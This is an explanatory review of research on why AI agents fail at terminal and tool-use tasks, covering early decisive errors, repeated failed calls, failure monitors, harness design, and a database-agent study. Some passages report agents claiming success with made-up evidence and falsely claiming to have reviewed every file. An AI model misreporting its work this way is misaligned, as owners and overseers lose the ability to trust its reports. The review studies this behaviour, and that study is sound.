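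The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came in the first quarter.

In one of these runs, GPT-5 tried to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history the program Git records. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and GPT-5 treated that as success, but it was still in the original folder. The search had probably found no repository, in which case this command stays in the current folder without reporting an error. By step 6, GPT-5 had settled on the wrong folder, and from step 7 to step 22 it wrote all the pages there without any error message. At step 23, Git failed to add the files because the folder was not a repository. Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, at step 3 would have revealed the mistake 20 steps earlier.

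### Why is the recovery window only one step?

The recovery window is the number of steps between the decisive error and lock-in. Its median is one step, although the medians for those two moments are about five steps apart. This is possible because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. Five invented runs show how:

| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Window |
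|---|---|---|---|
| A | step 3 | step 3 | 0 |
| B | step 5 | step 9 | 4 |
| C | step 7 | step 15 | 8 |
| D | step 12 | step 12 | 0 |
| E | step 20 | step 21 | 1 |
| Median | step 7 | step 12 | 1 |

The real recovery windows were just as uneven. The decisive error left no steps to recover in 39.1% of failed runs, at least three in 43.9%, and more than ten in 239 runs (20%). A check after every tenth step would come too late for the typical failure, but in time for the runs with more than ten steps left.

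"Unrecoverable" here means only that nobody saw the agent recover. All of these runs failed, so the labels can't show whether the agent would have recovered on another try from the same point.

### What causes the decisive error?

Zhao and colleagues assigned each decisive error one cause. In 57.9% of cases, the agent misused information available to it. In 32.8% it lacked the knowledge or skill, and in 9.4% the cause lay mostly in the environment.

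| Group | Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misused information | Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Misused information | Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Misused information | Misreading output | 4.4% |
| Misused information | Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Misused information | Acting before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Lack of competence | Missing knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
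| Lack of competence | Carrying out a sound plan badly | 8.8% |
| Environment | Outside obstacle | 8.8% |
| Environment | Other | 0.6% |

Unchecked assumptions caused more failures than anything else. In a job much like the finance directory one, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create /srv/shared for a research group. Its first command started with `sudo`, a program that runs other commands with administrator rights. The shell returned "sudo: not found", which meant the program was missing, but Gemini concluded that it lacked permission.

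Gemini then ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`. A shell runs what follows `&&` only if what precedes it succeeds, so the second "sudo: not found" implied that /srv/shared now existed. Gemini treated the error as another refusal. After more attempts, it created the directory inside its own home folder, which was under /root, the administrator's folder, so it had almost certainly had full rights from the start and never needed `sudo`. Its final check confirmed that all the access rules were in place, but it had applied them to the wrong directory.

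Misused information was the largest group for all 21 combinations of model and harness, with a share between 44% and 80%. This is encouraging because checking an assumption often takes little effort, while missing knowledge is harder to fix during a run. Gemini, for example, could have checked its assumption by running `whoami`, which prints the current account's name.

### What does the agent do after the error?

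Few agents stop once a run is lost. In 82% of failed runs, the agent carried on after lock-in without making progress. Zhao and colleagues sorted the runs by what the agent mostly did in its remaining steps:

| Main behavior after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
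| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents wasted the most steps when they repaired the wrong problem. They had noticed that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it, and each repair seemed plausible enough to lead to another.

The last behavior in the table, fabricated success, does the most damage to an owner's trust. The agent claims that the task is complete and makes up evidence to support the claim. This was the main behavior in 15% of failed runs and appeared in 26%. In 84% of the runs where it appeared, it started at or after lock-in, so it was usually a response to failure rather than the cause. An owner who relied on final messages would accept many of these runs as finished work.

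A current mid-sized model makes false claims too, although the evidence comes from a different kind of task. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files that fit within their context windows, then checked the trajectories to see which files each agent had opened. Qwen3.8-27B left at least one file unopened in 57 of 100 runs. It claimed to have reviewed everything in 42 of those 57 runs (74%) and admitted the gap in only 10. Claude Fable 5, a frontier model, made the same false claim in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs (also 74%), so a larger model would not necessarily report its work more honestly. Overstating what was read is less serious than inventing evidence. The study used another language model to judge what each agent's report claimed.

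A run can succeed despite errors. Zhao and colleagues examined 610 successful runs and found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of them. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12. An agent still trying to fix an error after a dozen steps has probably misdiagnosed it.

Successful and failed runs contained visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). The agent responded to at least one signal before it was too late in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Part of this difference comes from how Zhao and colleagues measured it, because many failed runs became unrecoverable at the decisive error itself, which left the agent little time to respond.

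### Do these findings hold for smaller models?

The seven models were all frontier models of 2025. None was small, and only Devstral 2, with 123 billion parameters, is known to be mid-sized. Its results were unremarkable. It passed 31% to 41% of tasks depending on the harness, about as many as Claude Sonnet 4, and misuse of information caused 52% to 59% of its failures.

The best evidence on smaller models comes from a code-repair experiment. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took failed SWE-bench Verified runs by Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B and rebuilt the container as it was at many points in each run. They had the agent continue from each point repeatedly, with fresh random choices each time. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the agent's chance of success from that point, so a mistake appears as a drop in that share.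 They ran 15,576 continuations for the 27B model's 47 failed runs.

The largest drop in the chance of success came early for both models, at a median of 27% of the way through the run for Qwen3.5-9B and 28% for Qwen3.6-27B. Zhao and colleagues' finding that runs go wrong in the first quarter or so therefore seems to hold for smaller models. In one of the 27B model's runs, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code, and its chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32, long before any test failed.

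But about two-thirds of the failures had no single decisive error. In 40 of the 60 failed runs by Qwen3.5-9B and 30 of the 47 by Qwen3.6-27B, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single drop accounted for half of the loss. Zhao and colleagues assigned exactly one decisive error to every failed run, which probably makes failure look more sudden than it is.

The experiment also raises doubts about hindsight labels. Four language models marked the first mistake in each run, but the agent's chance of success had not fallen at about two-thirds of the steps they chose. A human engineer did only somewhat better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 labeled steps tested. Zhao and colleagues' labelers looked for the decisive error rather than the first, so their labels may be more accurate, but nobody has tested them this way.

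The causes of failure are less likely to carry over to small models. Shen and colleagues gave each model eight attempts at each of 150 tasks. Qwen3.6-27B failed all eight attempts on 28 tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B did so on 65. When an agent has almost no chance of success from the start, its run contains no decisive error. Lack of competence therefore probably causes a larger share of small models' failures than the 32.8% that Zhao and colleagues found.

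Zhao and colleagues also excluded runs that timed out or ended abnormally. Qwen3.5-9B reached the limit of 100 steps in 48% of its attempts at those 150 tasks, compared with 8% for Qwen3.6-27B. The study thus leaves out a kind of failure that is especially common in small models.

### Can a monitor catch a failure early?

If runs go wrong early and then waste many steps, a second model watching the agent could stop them. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs, half of them failures, and asking whether each run was already lost. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of lost runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

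Giving the monitor the requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one, raising the share of these failures caught from 3% to 22%. It made little difference for failures caused by the environment (38% and 42%), since those usually produce easily recognized error messages. A monitor is therefore more useful if its owner gives it the full request as well as the agent's commands.

A monitor trained to catch failing runs can do somewhat better, even on small models. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified runs by Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows the share of failing runs it caught when set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. For comparison, they also tried a rule based only on the number of steps so far.

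| Agent | Trained monitor | Step count alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.5% | 19.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.2% | 20.8% |

For the small model, counting steps worked as well as the trained monitor, probably because many of the model's failed runs are very long. The monitor acted sooner, however, which saved 15.7% of all tokens, compared with 10.9% for step counting.

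Such monitors may partly be detecting how hard the task is. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor for GPT and Claude agents. By the fifth step, when it scored one failing run and one successful run, it gave the failing run the higher risk about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the two runs could come from different tasks, the monitor could beat chance just by recognizing hard tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped only 5% of failing runs while letting 99% of successful ones continue.

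Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, removed this effect by comparing attempts at the same task. They used 147,002 code-repair runs, including many by the mid-sized Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. After 20,000 tokens, their monitors ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 50% of the time, no better than chance. In the largest set of runs, which came from a 480-billion-parameter model, most agents had run tests by then and a third had edited code.

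This doesn't contradict the early drops in the chance of success that Shen and colleagues measured. In their runs by Qwen3.6-27B, the decisive step was usually an ordinary one, such as reading a file, from which the agent drew the wrong conclusion. The chance of success can therefore collapse without anything unusual appearing in the text. Models that look harder for mistakes also find harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

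Stopping a run early is therefore more useful for saving computation than for completing more tasks. When Srinivasan and colleagues simulated restarting the lowest-scoring half of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's runs, with a total limit of 75,000 tokens per task, the success rate in one harness fell from 28.7% to 20.7%. Wang and colleagues raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8% by giving the new attempt a fresh budget and the option of reusing the old attempt's edits, but this used 44% more tokens. Without the old edits, the success rate reached only 66.8%.

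## Why do small models repeat a command that has just failed?

Repeating steps is one of the most common problems in failed terminal runs by small models. The usual explanation is that a small model doesn't understand the error message. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether the harness itself makes repetition more likely.

After a failed tool call, the call and its error message usually stay in the prompt. The error should steer the model away from repeating the call, but language models also tend to reproduce text already in their prompt, including the failed call.

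### Corrective gain

Gumaan studied six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters: three SmolLM2 models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. The main tests used a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Gumaan put one error into each of a set of correct calls, such as a misspelled tool name or a missing argument, so that every model faced the same mistakes. Gumaan then calculated the probability each model assigned to the failed call before and after the failure appeared in the prompt, without having the models generate any text.

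Corrective gain is the drop in a failed call's log-probability once the failure is recorded. It is measured in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7. The gain is positive if the record makes the model less likely to repeat the call, and negative if it makes repetition more likely.

To separate the effect of the call from the effect of the error, Gumaan also scored a prompt in which a neutral message, "Call recorded.", follows the call. This splits the change into two terms:

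- copying term = log-probability after the neutral message − log-probability before the attempt
- meaning term = log-probability after the error − log-probability after the neutral message

The two terms add up to the corrective gain with its sign reversed.

Suppose the model has to look up Dana Bergmann. The correct call is `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`, and the failed call has an extra "s" in the tool's name. The starting value in the table is invented, but the increases are the averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

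| Prompt contains | Log-probability of `find_contacts(name='Dana Bergmann')` | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt yet | −16.00 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| The call and "Call recorded." | −6.09 | 1 in 440 |
| The call and its error message | −2.09 | 1 in 8 |

The failure record made the same mistake much more likely, raising its log-probability from −16.00 to −2.09. The corrective gain is therefore −16.00 − (−2.09) = −13.91 nats. Of the 13.91-nat increase, the copying term accounts for −6.09 − (−16.00) = 9.91 nats and the meaning term for −2.09 − (−6.09) = 4.00 nats.

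### How much does copying matter?

The gain averaged −17.4 nats across the six models and was negative for every model, and for at least 90% of the individual calls in each. Gumaan repeated the test on three of the models with short Python programs that each contained one mistake, using the Python interpreter's own error messages. The effect per token was about the same size.

Gumaan also compared each failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after the failure. An agent could also write something other than these four calls, so this share is not the chance that it would repeat the failed one.

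Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the models would have repeated the failed call word for word in an average of 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. The rate differed widely between model families, from 27% to 43% for the SmolLM2 models to 3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and zero for the other two.

Copying accounted for 83% of the total effect. Error messages for tool calls made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because they mention the tool and its arguments again. Error messages in the Python programs made repetition slightly less likely, so the models could make some use of them, but copying had a much larger effect.

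In two of the models, neither shortening the error message nor lengthening it to name the correct argument measurably changed the chance of repetition. A second failure of the same call raised the call's log-probability by another 3.3 nats, so an agent that has already repeated a call becomes more likely to repeat it again. When the prompt contained a different failed call instead, the log-probability of the original call was 13.7 nats lower. Most of the effect therefore depends on the exact call being in the prompt.

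### Which remedies work?

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own actions on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task.

| What the harness does after a failure | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 10 of 24 |
| Also tells the model not to repeat it | 24% | 17% | 14 of 24 |
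| Describes the failure without quoting the call | 16% | 8% | 8 of 24 |
| Keeps the call but bans the failed string | 8% | 12% | 10 of 24 |
| Describes the failure and bans the string | 7% | 4% | 8 of 24 |
| Deletes the attempt | 80% | 67% | 8 of 24 |

A harness can describe a failure without an extra model request, because it already has the error type. For example, it might record only that the first attempt failed because the tool does not exist. In the probability tests, such descriptions removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that the attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the failed call. In the free runs, descriptions halved the rate of exact repetition, but this could be chance, since there were only 24 tasks.

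The ban works during generation. If the model has reproduced all but the last token of a failed call, the harness blocks that token. This clearly reduced repetition, but the model did not complete any more tasks. In the task with the most repeats, the model had to save a converted distance to a file. With the standard harness, it sent the same invalid `write_file` call five times. With the ban, it added pieces of the error message to the call as an extra argument, which did not fix the problem.

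Telling the model not to repeat a failed call had no clear effect on repetition, but the model completed four more tasks. Gumaan treats this gain as real. Judging by the published interval, the model seems to have gained four tasks and lost none, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight.

Deleting the failed attempt from the prompt made repetition much worse. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt always produces the same output. Deletion restores the prompt that led to the failure, so the model repeats the same call until it runs out of steps. Random sampling would reduce this problem because a new attempt could produce a different call.

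*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026), by contrast, recommends clearing the context before a retry, on the assumption that each step is more likely to go wrong when an earlier failed attempt is still in the prompt. If attempts were independent, pass@3 on the paper's SWE-bench Verified data would be 98.6%, but it was 81.2%. Yang's model fits the data if the error rate per step is 7.1 times as high after a failure. However, differences in task difficulty could produce the same gap, so the fit doesn't show that failed attempts in the prompt caused it.

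None of Gumaan's remedies convincingly raised task success. Besides repeating commands, the model in 18% of its actions wrote ordinary prose where the harness required a call.

### Do larger models behave the same way?

The models Gumaan tested are far smaller than the ones people normally use as agents. The effect weakened with size, from −23.9 nats in the smallest SmolLM2 model to −13.9 in the largest. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, depending on which model is left out, and Gumaan advises against relying on this estimate.

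In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite effect in Qwen3-8B. They used CodeGym, which turns coding problems into sequences of tool calls. At 300 points in the model's runs, they compared its next action with and without the record of its most recent call and result. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

Model size could explain the difference, but the calls tested probably matter too. Gumaan wrote the failed calls, and none was any model's first choice before the failure, so their probability had much more room to rise than to fall. Chen and colleagues tested calls that Qwen3-8B had chosen itself, and these had not necessarily failed. In a related test, the model made such a call 74% of the time before first running it, but only 5% of the time right after.

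Gumaan's free runs fit this explanation. When Qwen2.5-0.5B made its own mistakes, keeping the failed call in the prompt led to far fewer repeats than deleting it. Keeping the failed call therefore seems to help with mistakes a model is already inclined to make, although copying weakens the benefit.

Larger models still repeat themselves, especially when the harness shortens their history. Chen and colleagues counted the runs in which a model repeated a call and got the same result:

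| Model | Full history | History summarized above 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |

Summaries that included a list of past actions did not clearly help Qwen3-8B, which still looped in 52% to 63% of runs. An owner therefore can't assume that the model will use a list of failed commands after compaction.

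*TIDE* (2026) also found that larger models usually loop less, but not always. In a web-shopping test, loops took up 37% of Qwen3-4B's actions but only 6% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid, the larger model looped slightly more (38% versus 32%).

Blocking repeated calls didn't make Qwen3-8B more successful. Chen and colleagues tested a harness that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. The model still proposed a repeated call in 71% of tasks, compared with 70% without the block, and its success rate stayed at 25%. Reminding the model when it got stuck didn't help either. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the share of runs that looped from 57% to 63%, so random sampling alone doesn't prevent loops.

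Past errors can also affect a model without making it repeat an exact call. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to keep a running total. The more wrong answers they planted in the history, the less accurate later answers became. Larger models were also affected, but reasoning before each answer largely removed the effect.

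*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight kinds of reasoning task. Failed attempts in the prompt lowered performance by 10% to 20%, and new answers tended to contain errors similar in structure to the earlier ones. Feedback from outside the model did not eliminate the problem. A mid-sized agent might therefore avoid sending the same command twice but keep trying variations of the same bad idea.

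### Can training teach recovery?

Ordinary reinforcement learning discourages failed calls without showing the model what to do next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added practice at recovery in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*. When a model made a bad call during training, they appended an error message, had the model try again several times from that point, and rewarded the better attempts. The failed call stayed in the prompt, so the model had to learn to recover despite it.

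On a benchmark of simulated tool calls, this method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 28.8% to 46.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 42.8%, so most of the gain did not depend on the recovery practice. With the practice, the share of runs that succeeded after an error rose 5.7 points more than with ordinary training. Ordinary training still had lower accuracy when given the same number of updates.

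Qwen3-8B also scored higher when it was trained with error messages specific to each mistake (46.8%) than with a generic message (44.0%). Gumaan found that the wording of errors made almost no difference to much smaller models without this training, so models may need to learn how to use detailed messages. In one file-management task, the trained model searched for a missing file before trying again, while the untrained model kept sending invalid calls.

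*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on more than 50,000 records of failures and recoveries, in which GPT-5 wrote the recovery steps. When an error occurred in use, the system also looked up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applied its remedy. Llama-3.1-8B's recovery rate rose from 22% to 80%, and its task success from 17% to 79%. Without the lookup, recovery was 49% and success 43%, so the stored examples accounted for a large part of the improvement. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, so these figures are weak evidence about recovery from real errors.

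Chen and colleagues used a model's own loops as training material. For each repeated call, they found the first later action that broke the loop and trained the model to prefer that action. They did not need to know whether the run had succeeded.

| Model | Runs with loops, before → after | Tasks completed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% |
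| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% |

Qwen3-8B almost stopped looping, but it completed hardly any more tasks. Part of the drop in loops came from answering sooner, which cut its average run from 15 steps to fewer than 5. Shorter runs don't explain the whole drop, because loops also became rarer at each stage of a run. The other three models' completion rates rose by about 6 to 7 points, which suggests they made better use of the steps they saved.

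On Terminal-Bench, the method also reduced the number of duplicate calls that achieved nothing from 16.6 to 6.9 per task. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the agent completed more of those tasks.

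## Is it the model that fails, or the software around it?

With the same weights, Qwen3.5-9B completes 43% of TBLite tasks in one harness and 25% in another. A run can fail because of the model, the harness or a poor match between them, and the record of the run often doesn't show which.

### What differs between harnesses

In October 2026, Suvarna and colleagues ran their three models in four harnesses.

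| Harness | How the model issues a command | Shell between commands | Long histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | Bash commands | New shell each time | Kept in full |
| vanillux2agent | Native call to a Bash tool | Harness restores the earlier state | Kept in full |
| Terminus 2 | Keystrokes inside JSON, written as plain text | One live terminal stays open | Model summarizes them when space runs low |
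| OpenHands | Native calls to tools for the terminal, file editing and task tracking | One shell stays open | Harness condenses them |

In a native tool call, the model uses a format it learned in training, and the software that serves the model extracts the command. For Terminus 2, the model must write keystrokes in JSON, a strict notation of braces, quotes and named fields. One missing brace makes the reply unreadable unless the harness repairs it. Terminus 2 tries to repair such errors, and vanillux2agent also tolerates formatting errors. Similarly, if an agent moves into /srv/reports with one command, the next command starts there only if the harness preserves the shell's state.

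The scores are the average share of TBLite tasks completed over three trials:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | vanillux2agent | Terminus 2 | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.0% | 43.1% | 40.1% | 25.0% |
| Tmax-9B | 57.7% | 55.1% | 47.1% | 49.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.8% | 79.7% | 84.2% | 72.8% |

Terminus 2 is the best harness for GLM-5.2 and the worst for Tmax-9B. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with its keystrokes and complicated format. But Qwen3.5-9B, the model that Tmax-9B was trained from, lost only 3 points with Terminus 2. The extra training may have made Tmax-9B more dependent on one way of issuing commands, though it still beat Qwen3.5-9B in all four harnesses.

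Small differences in this table mean little. GLM-5.2 scored 79.7% here with the vanillux2agent harness, but averaged 72.8% with the same harness over 32 attempts per task. Tmax-9B's scores in Terminus 2 and OpenHands are too close to rank. The 18-point drop for Qwen3.5-9B in OpenHands is much less likely to be noise.

### Does the command arrive as written?

A harness can also change a correct command before it runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared what models wrote with what the shell or program received. All ten harnesses tested altered some commands on at least one operating system.

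Terminus 2 can make a working command fail because it types into an interactive shell, which gives some characters a special meaning. Suppose an agent sets a password with `echo "anna:Spring!day" | chpasswd`. The command works in a script, but an interactive Bash shell reads `!day` as a reference to the last command that began with "day". If there is no such command, Bash prints "event not found" and discards the line.

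Commands are rarely altered this way on Linux. Of 4,356 scored leaderboard runs with Terminus 2 and a related harness, 137 contained keystrokes that were changed this way or through tab completion. Four harnesses that pass commands straight to Bash altered none. On Windows, Claude Code altered 12% of the commands that contained long text, embedded files or double backslashes. In recorded work sessions on Windows, 426 commands failed with a Bash or Python parse error, but 306 of them were valid as the model wrote them. The model then received an error about its own text and often rewrote a correct command.

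The way a model issues commands can also distort comparisons between models. Qwen2.5-72B solved 29 more of 135 chains of tool calls than the 70-billion-parameter Hermes-3. Most of that lead disappeared when both had to write shell commands, even when every command arrived intact.

### Does a new harness change more than a second run?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a 15-point range in Kimi K2 Thinking's scores on SWE-bench Verified across different harnesses. Many comparisons of this kind rely on a single run of each model and harness pairing, so part of the range could be due to chance.

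In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B, in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode). They also reran the same pairings of model and harness to measure how much results varied by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%. No harness led across all the models. In a small check on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed 19 or 20 of 50 tasks in each harness.

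Some pairings of model and software did work badly. On 445 easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.1% in OpenCode, compared with 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single reply. When the model reached that limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended at the limit, and 33 failed. Liu and Han raised the limit on 73 affected tasks, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though a gain of that size could be chance (p = 0.076). With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

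These results don't contradict the large drop for Qwen3.5-9B, because Liu and Han tested no model below 27 billion parameters. Weaker models may depend more on the harness. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed one harness component at a time for three Nemotron-3 models, with 30 to 550 billion parameters, and Mistral Medium 3.5. Ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files helped the models that were weak at Bash, while the others managed with Bash alone at lower cost. Making the agent keep a written plan mostly saved money for stronger models, but it raised the success of weaker ones by keeping them working long enough to attempt an edit.

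The harness can also affect how a run fails. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Each harness had its own typical failure, which was the same for both models. In OpenCode, for example, runs tended to idle until time ran out. Failure counts from a single harness therefore can't be attributed to the model alone.

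### Where did the database agents fail?

*What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of small and mid-sized models in a real product. It tests the agent in LibreDB Studio, an open-source database client. The agent investigates a database through read-only queries and must support every claim in its report by citing a query it ran or a snapshot of the database's structure. The server checks these citations. Over eleven days in 2026, the researchers tested 39 open models on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory, plus one hosted model for comparison. Most of the open models had between 1.7 and 35 billion parameters. The study included 8,199 runs in total, covering six kinds of work.

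The analysis covers 2,100 failed runs in which the agent had tools available and the log identified the model. In 1,590 of them (75.7%), the agent had used at least one tool. Bozoğlan and colleagues sort the failures into four classes:

- **Clock:** the run reached a time limit.
- **Capability:** the agent never used a tool.
- **Verification:** the agent filed a report, but the report did not pass the server's final check.
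- **Transport:** the agent used tools and had time left, but never submitted a result that the server accepted.

A run that timed out before using any tool fits both of the first two classes, so their shares depend on which rule is applied first.

| Class | Time limit checked first | Tool use checked first |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Clock | 25.8% | 18.8% |
| Verification | 20.7% | 20.7% |
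| Capability | 17.3% | 24.3% |

Capability is the smallest class under the first rule and the second largest under the other, a difference of 147 runs. The paper gives the overlap as 231 runs, which probably includes planning runs that the table leaves out. Bozoğlan and colleagues prefer to check the time limit first because almost all the overlapping runs produced no text, which looks more like a stalled machine than a model taking no action.

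Transport is the largest class under both rules, but it might not be for a different selection of models. It came first in only 74.5% of repeated resamples of the models, whereas the finding that most failures followed some use of tools held in 99.7%.

That finding is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because "capability" failures are only those in which the agent never used a tool. An agent that ran two queries, misunderstood the results and gave up would count as a transport failure, and the median transport failure did involve two successful tool calls. Showing that the software was at fault requires looking at the calls it rejected.

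### A rejected call with the right values

LibreDB Studio's log recorded why the server refused a call but not what the call contained. When the researchers began saving the contents, they found calls like this one, in which a model recommended a new index to speed up a slow query:

| What the model sent | What the server required |
|---|---|
| The SQL command, in a field named `change` | A kind of change from a fixed list in `change`, with the SQL elsewhere |
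| The explanation, in a field named `reason` | The explanation, in a field named `rationale` |
| One piece of evidence | A list of evidence, even for a single piece |

The server reported three missing fields, although the call contained all three values. The same model made this mistake in four of the 17 refused calls captured in the test. The error message named the missing fields each time, so a more informative message might not have helped. Gumaan's experiments on repeated calls also suggest this.

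Other failures were just as mechanical. Of 69 final messages that the researchers examined, 27 contained a complete tool call written as ordinary text, which the server never ran. None of these calls was valid JSON, and in 24 of them the last item of a list was closed twice. The server's rules also conflicted. One tool required a field named `presentation`, but if the model put that field in a call to a related tool, the server returned the message "remove presentation" and later failed the run because the field was absent.

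### Five changes to the server

Bozoğlan and colleagues then changed the server without touching the models or the prompts:

1. It recognizes a tool call written as ordinary text, even if the JSON is broken.
2. If SQL arrives in the `change` field, it works out the kind of change from the SQL.
3. If one required field is missing and one unknown field is present, it treats the unknown field as a misnamed one. It also accepts a single piece of evidence in place of a list.
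4. It corrects nearly right field names in simple calls with two fields.
5. If a field belongs to a different tool, it names that tool instead of telling the model to remove the field.

They tested six models again, with five runs on each of the six kinds of work.

| Model | Successful runs before | Successful runs after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 21 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 18 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
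| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Cogito 8B | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| GLM-4 | 0 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 18 of 28 | 24 of 28 |

The overall success rate rose from 38% to 78%, but the study can't show how much of the gain came from the changes. Bozoğlan and colleagues call the scores field observations because they ran no controlled test that isolated each change. The first change made no clear difference when they tried it alone. They had also picked models with low scores, and some of those models would probably have improved by chance on a second test (regression to the mean). For three of the models, the earlier scores combined runs from different days and settings. The study covers one product on one machine, and all its authors contribute to that product. Chance alone can't explain a rise from 0 to 21 successes, but other conditions on the laptop could also have changed.

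*Beyond Prompts* (2026) gives separate evidence that repairing calls helps. On a test of exact tool calls, better instructions raised accuracy by 5.8 points. Adding software that corrected the calls, for example by renaming `expression` to `math_expression`, brought the gain to 14.2 points.

A harness that is too tolerant can give models undeserved credit when it also scores them. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes two tiny models that got nearly identical scores for tool use, although the one with 600 million parameters wrote proper tool calls and the other, with about a billion, had never produced one.

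### A memory fault that looked like a weak model

Bozoğlan and colleagues also found that some apparent model failures came from the laptop running out of memory. A model needs memory for its context as well as its weights. Ollama, which served the models, reserved memory for each model's full advertised context window unless the user set a limit. One 12-billion-parameter model took up 7.1 gigabytes on disk but 51 gigabytes in memory, because its window was 262,144 tokens long. Free memory on the laptop fell to 6%.

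Under these conditions, a 3-billion-parameter model failed all five of its planning runs. Each run reached the 90-second limit, so the model looked unable to plan in the log. When the context window was capped at 32,768 tokens, the same model needed 5.1 gigabytes of memory and passed all five runs.

The fault was easy to miss. In one sample, the system reported 76% of memory free while a single model held most of it. Setting a cap on context size did not always work. Ollama's desktop application could restart its own uncapped server and take over the network port, so the capped server failed to start and the uncapped one handled requests instead. The only reliable check was Ollama's list of running models, which shows the context size of each.

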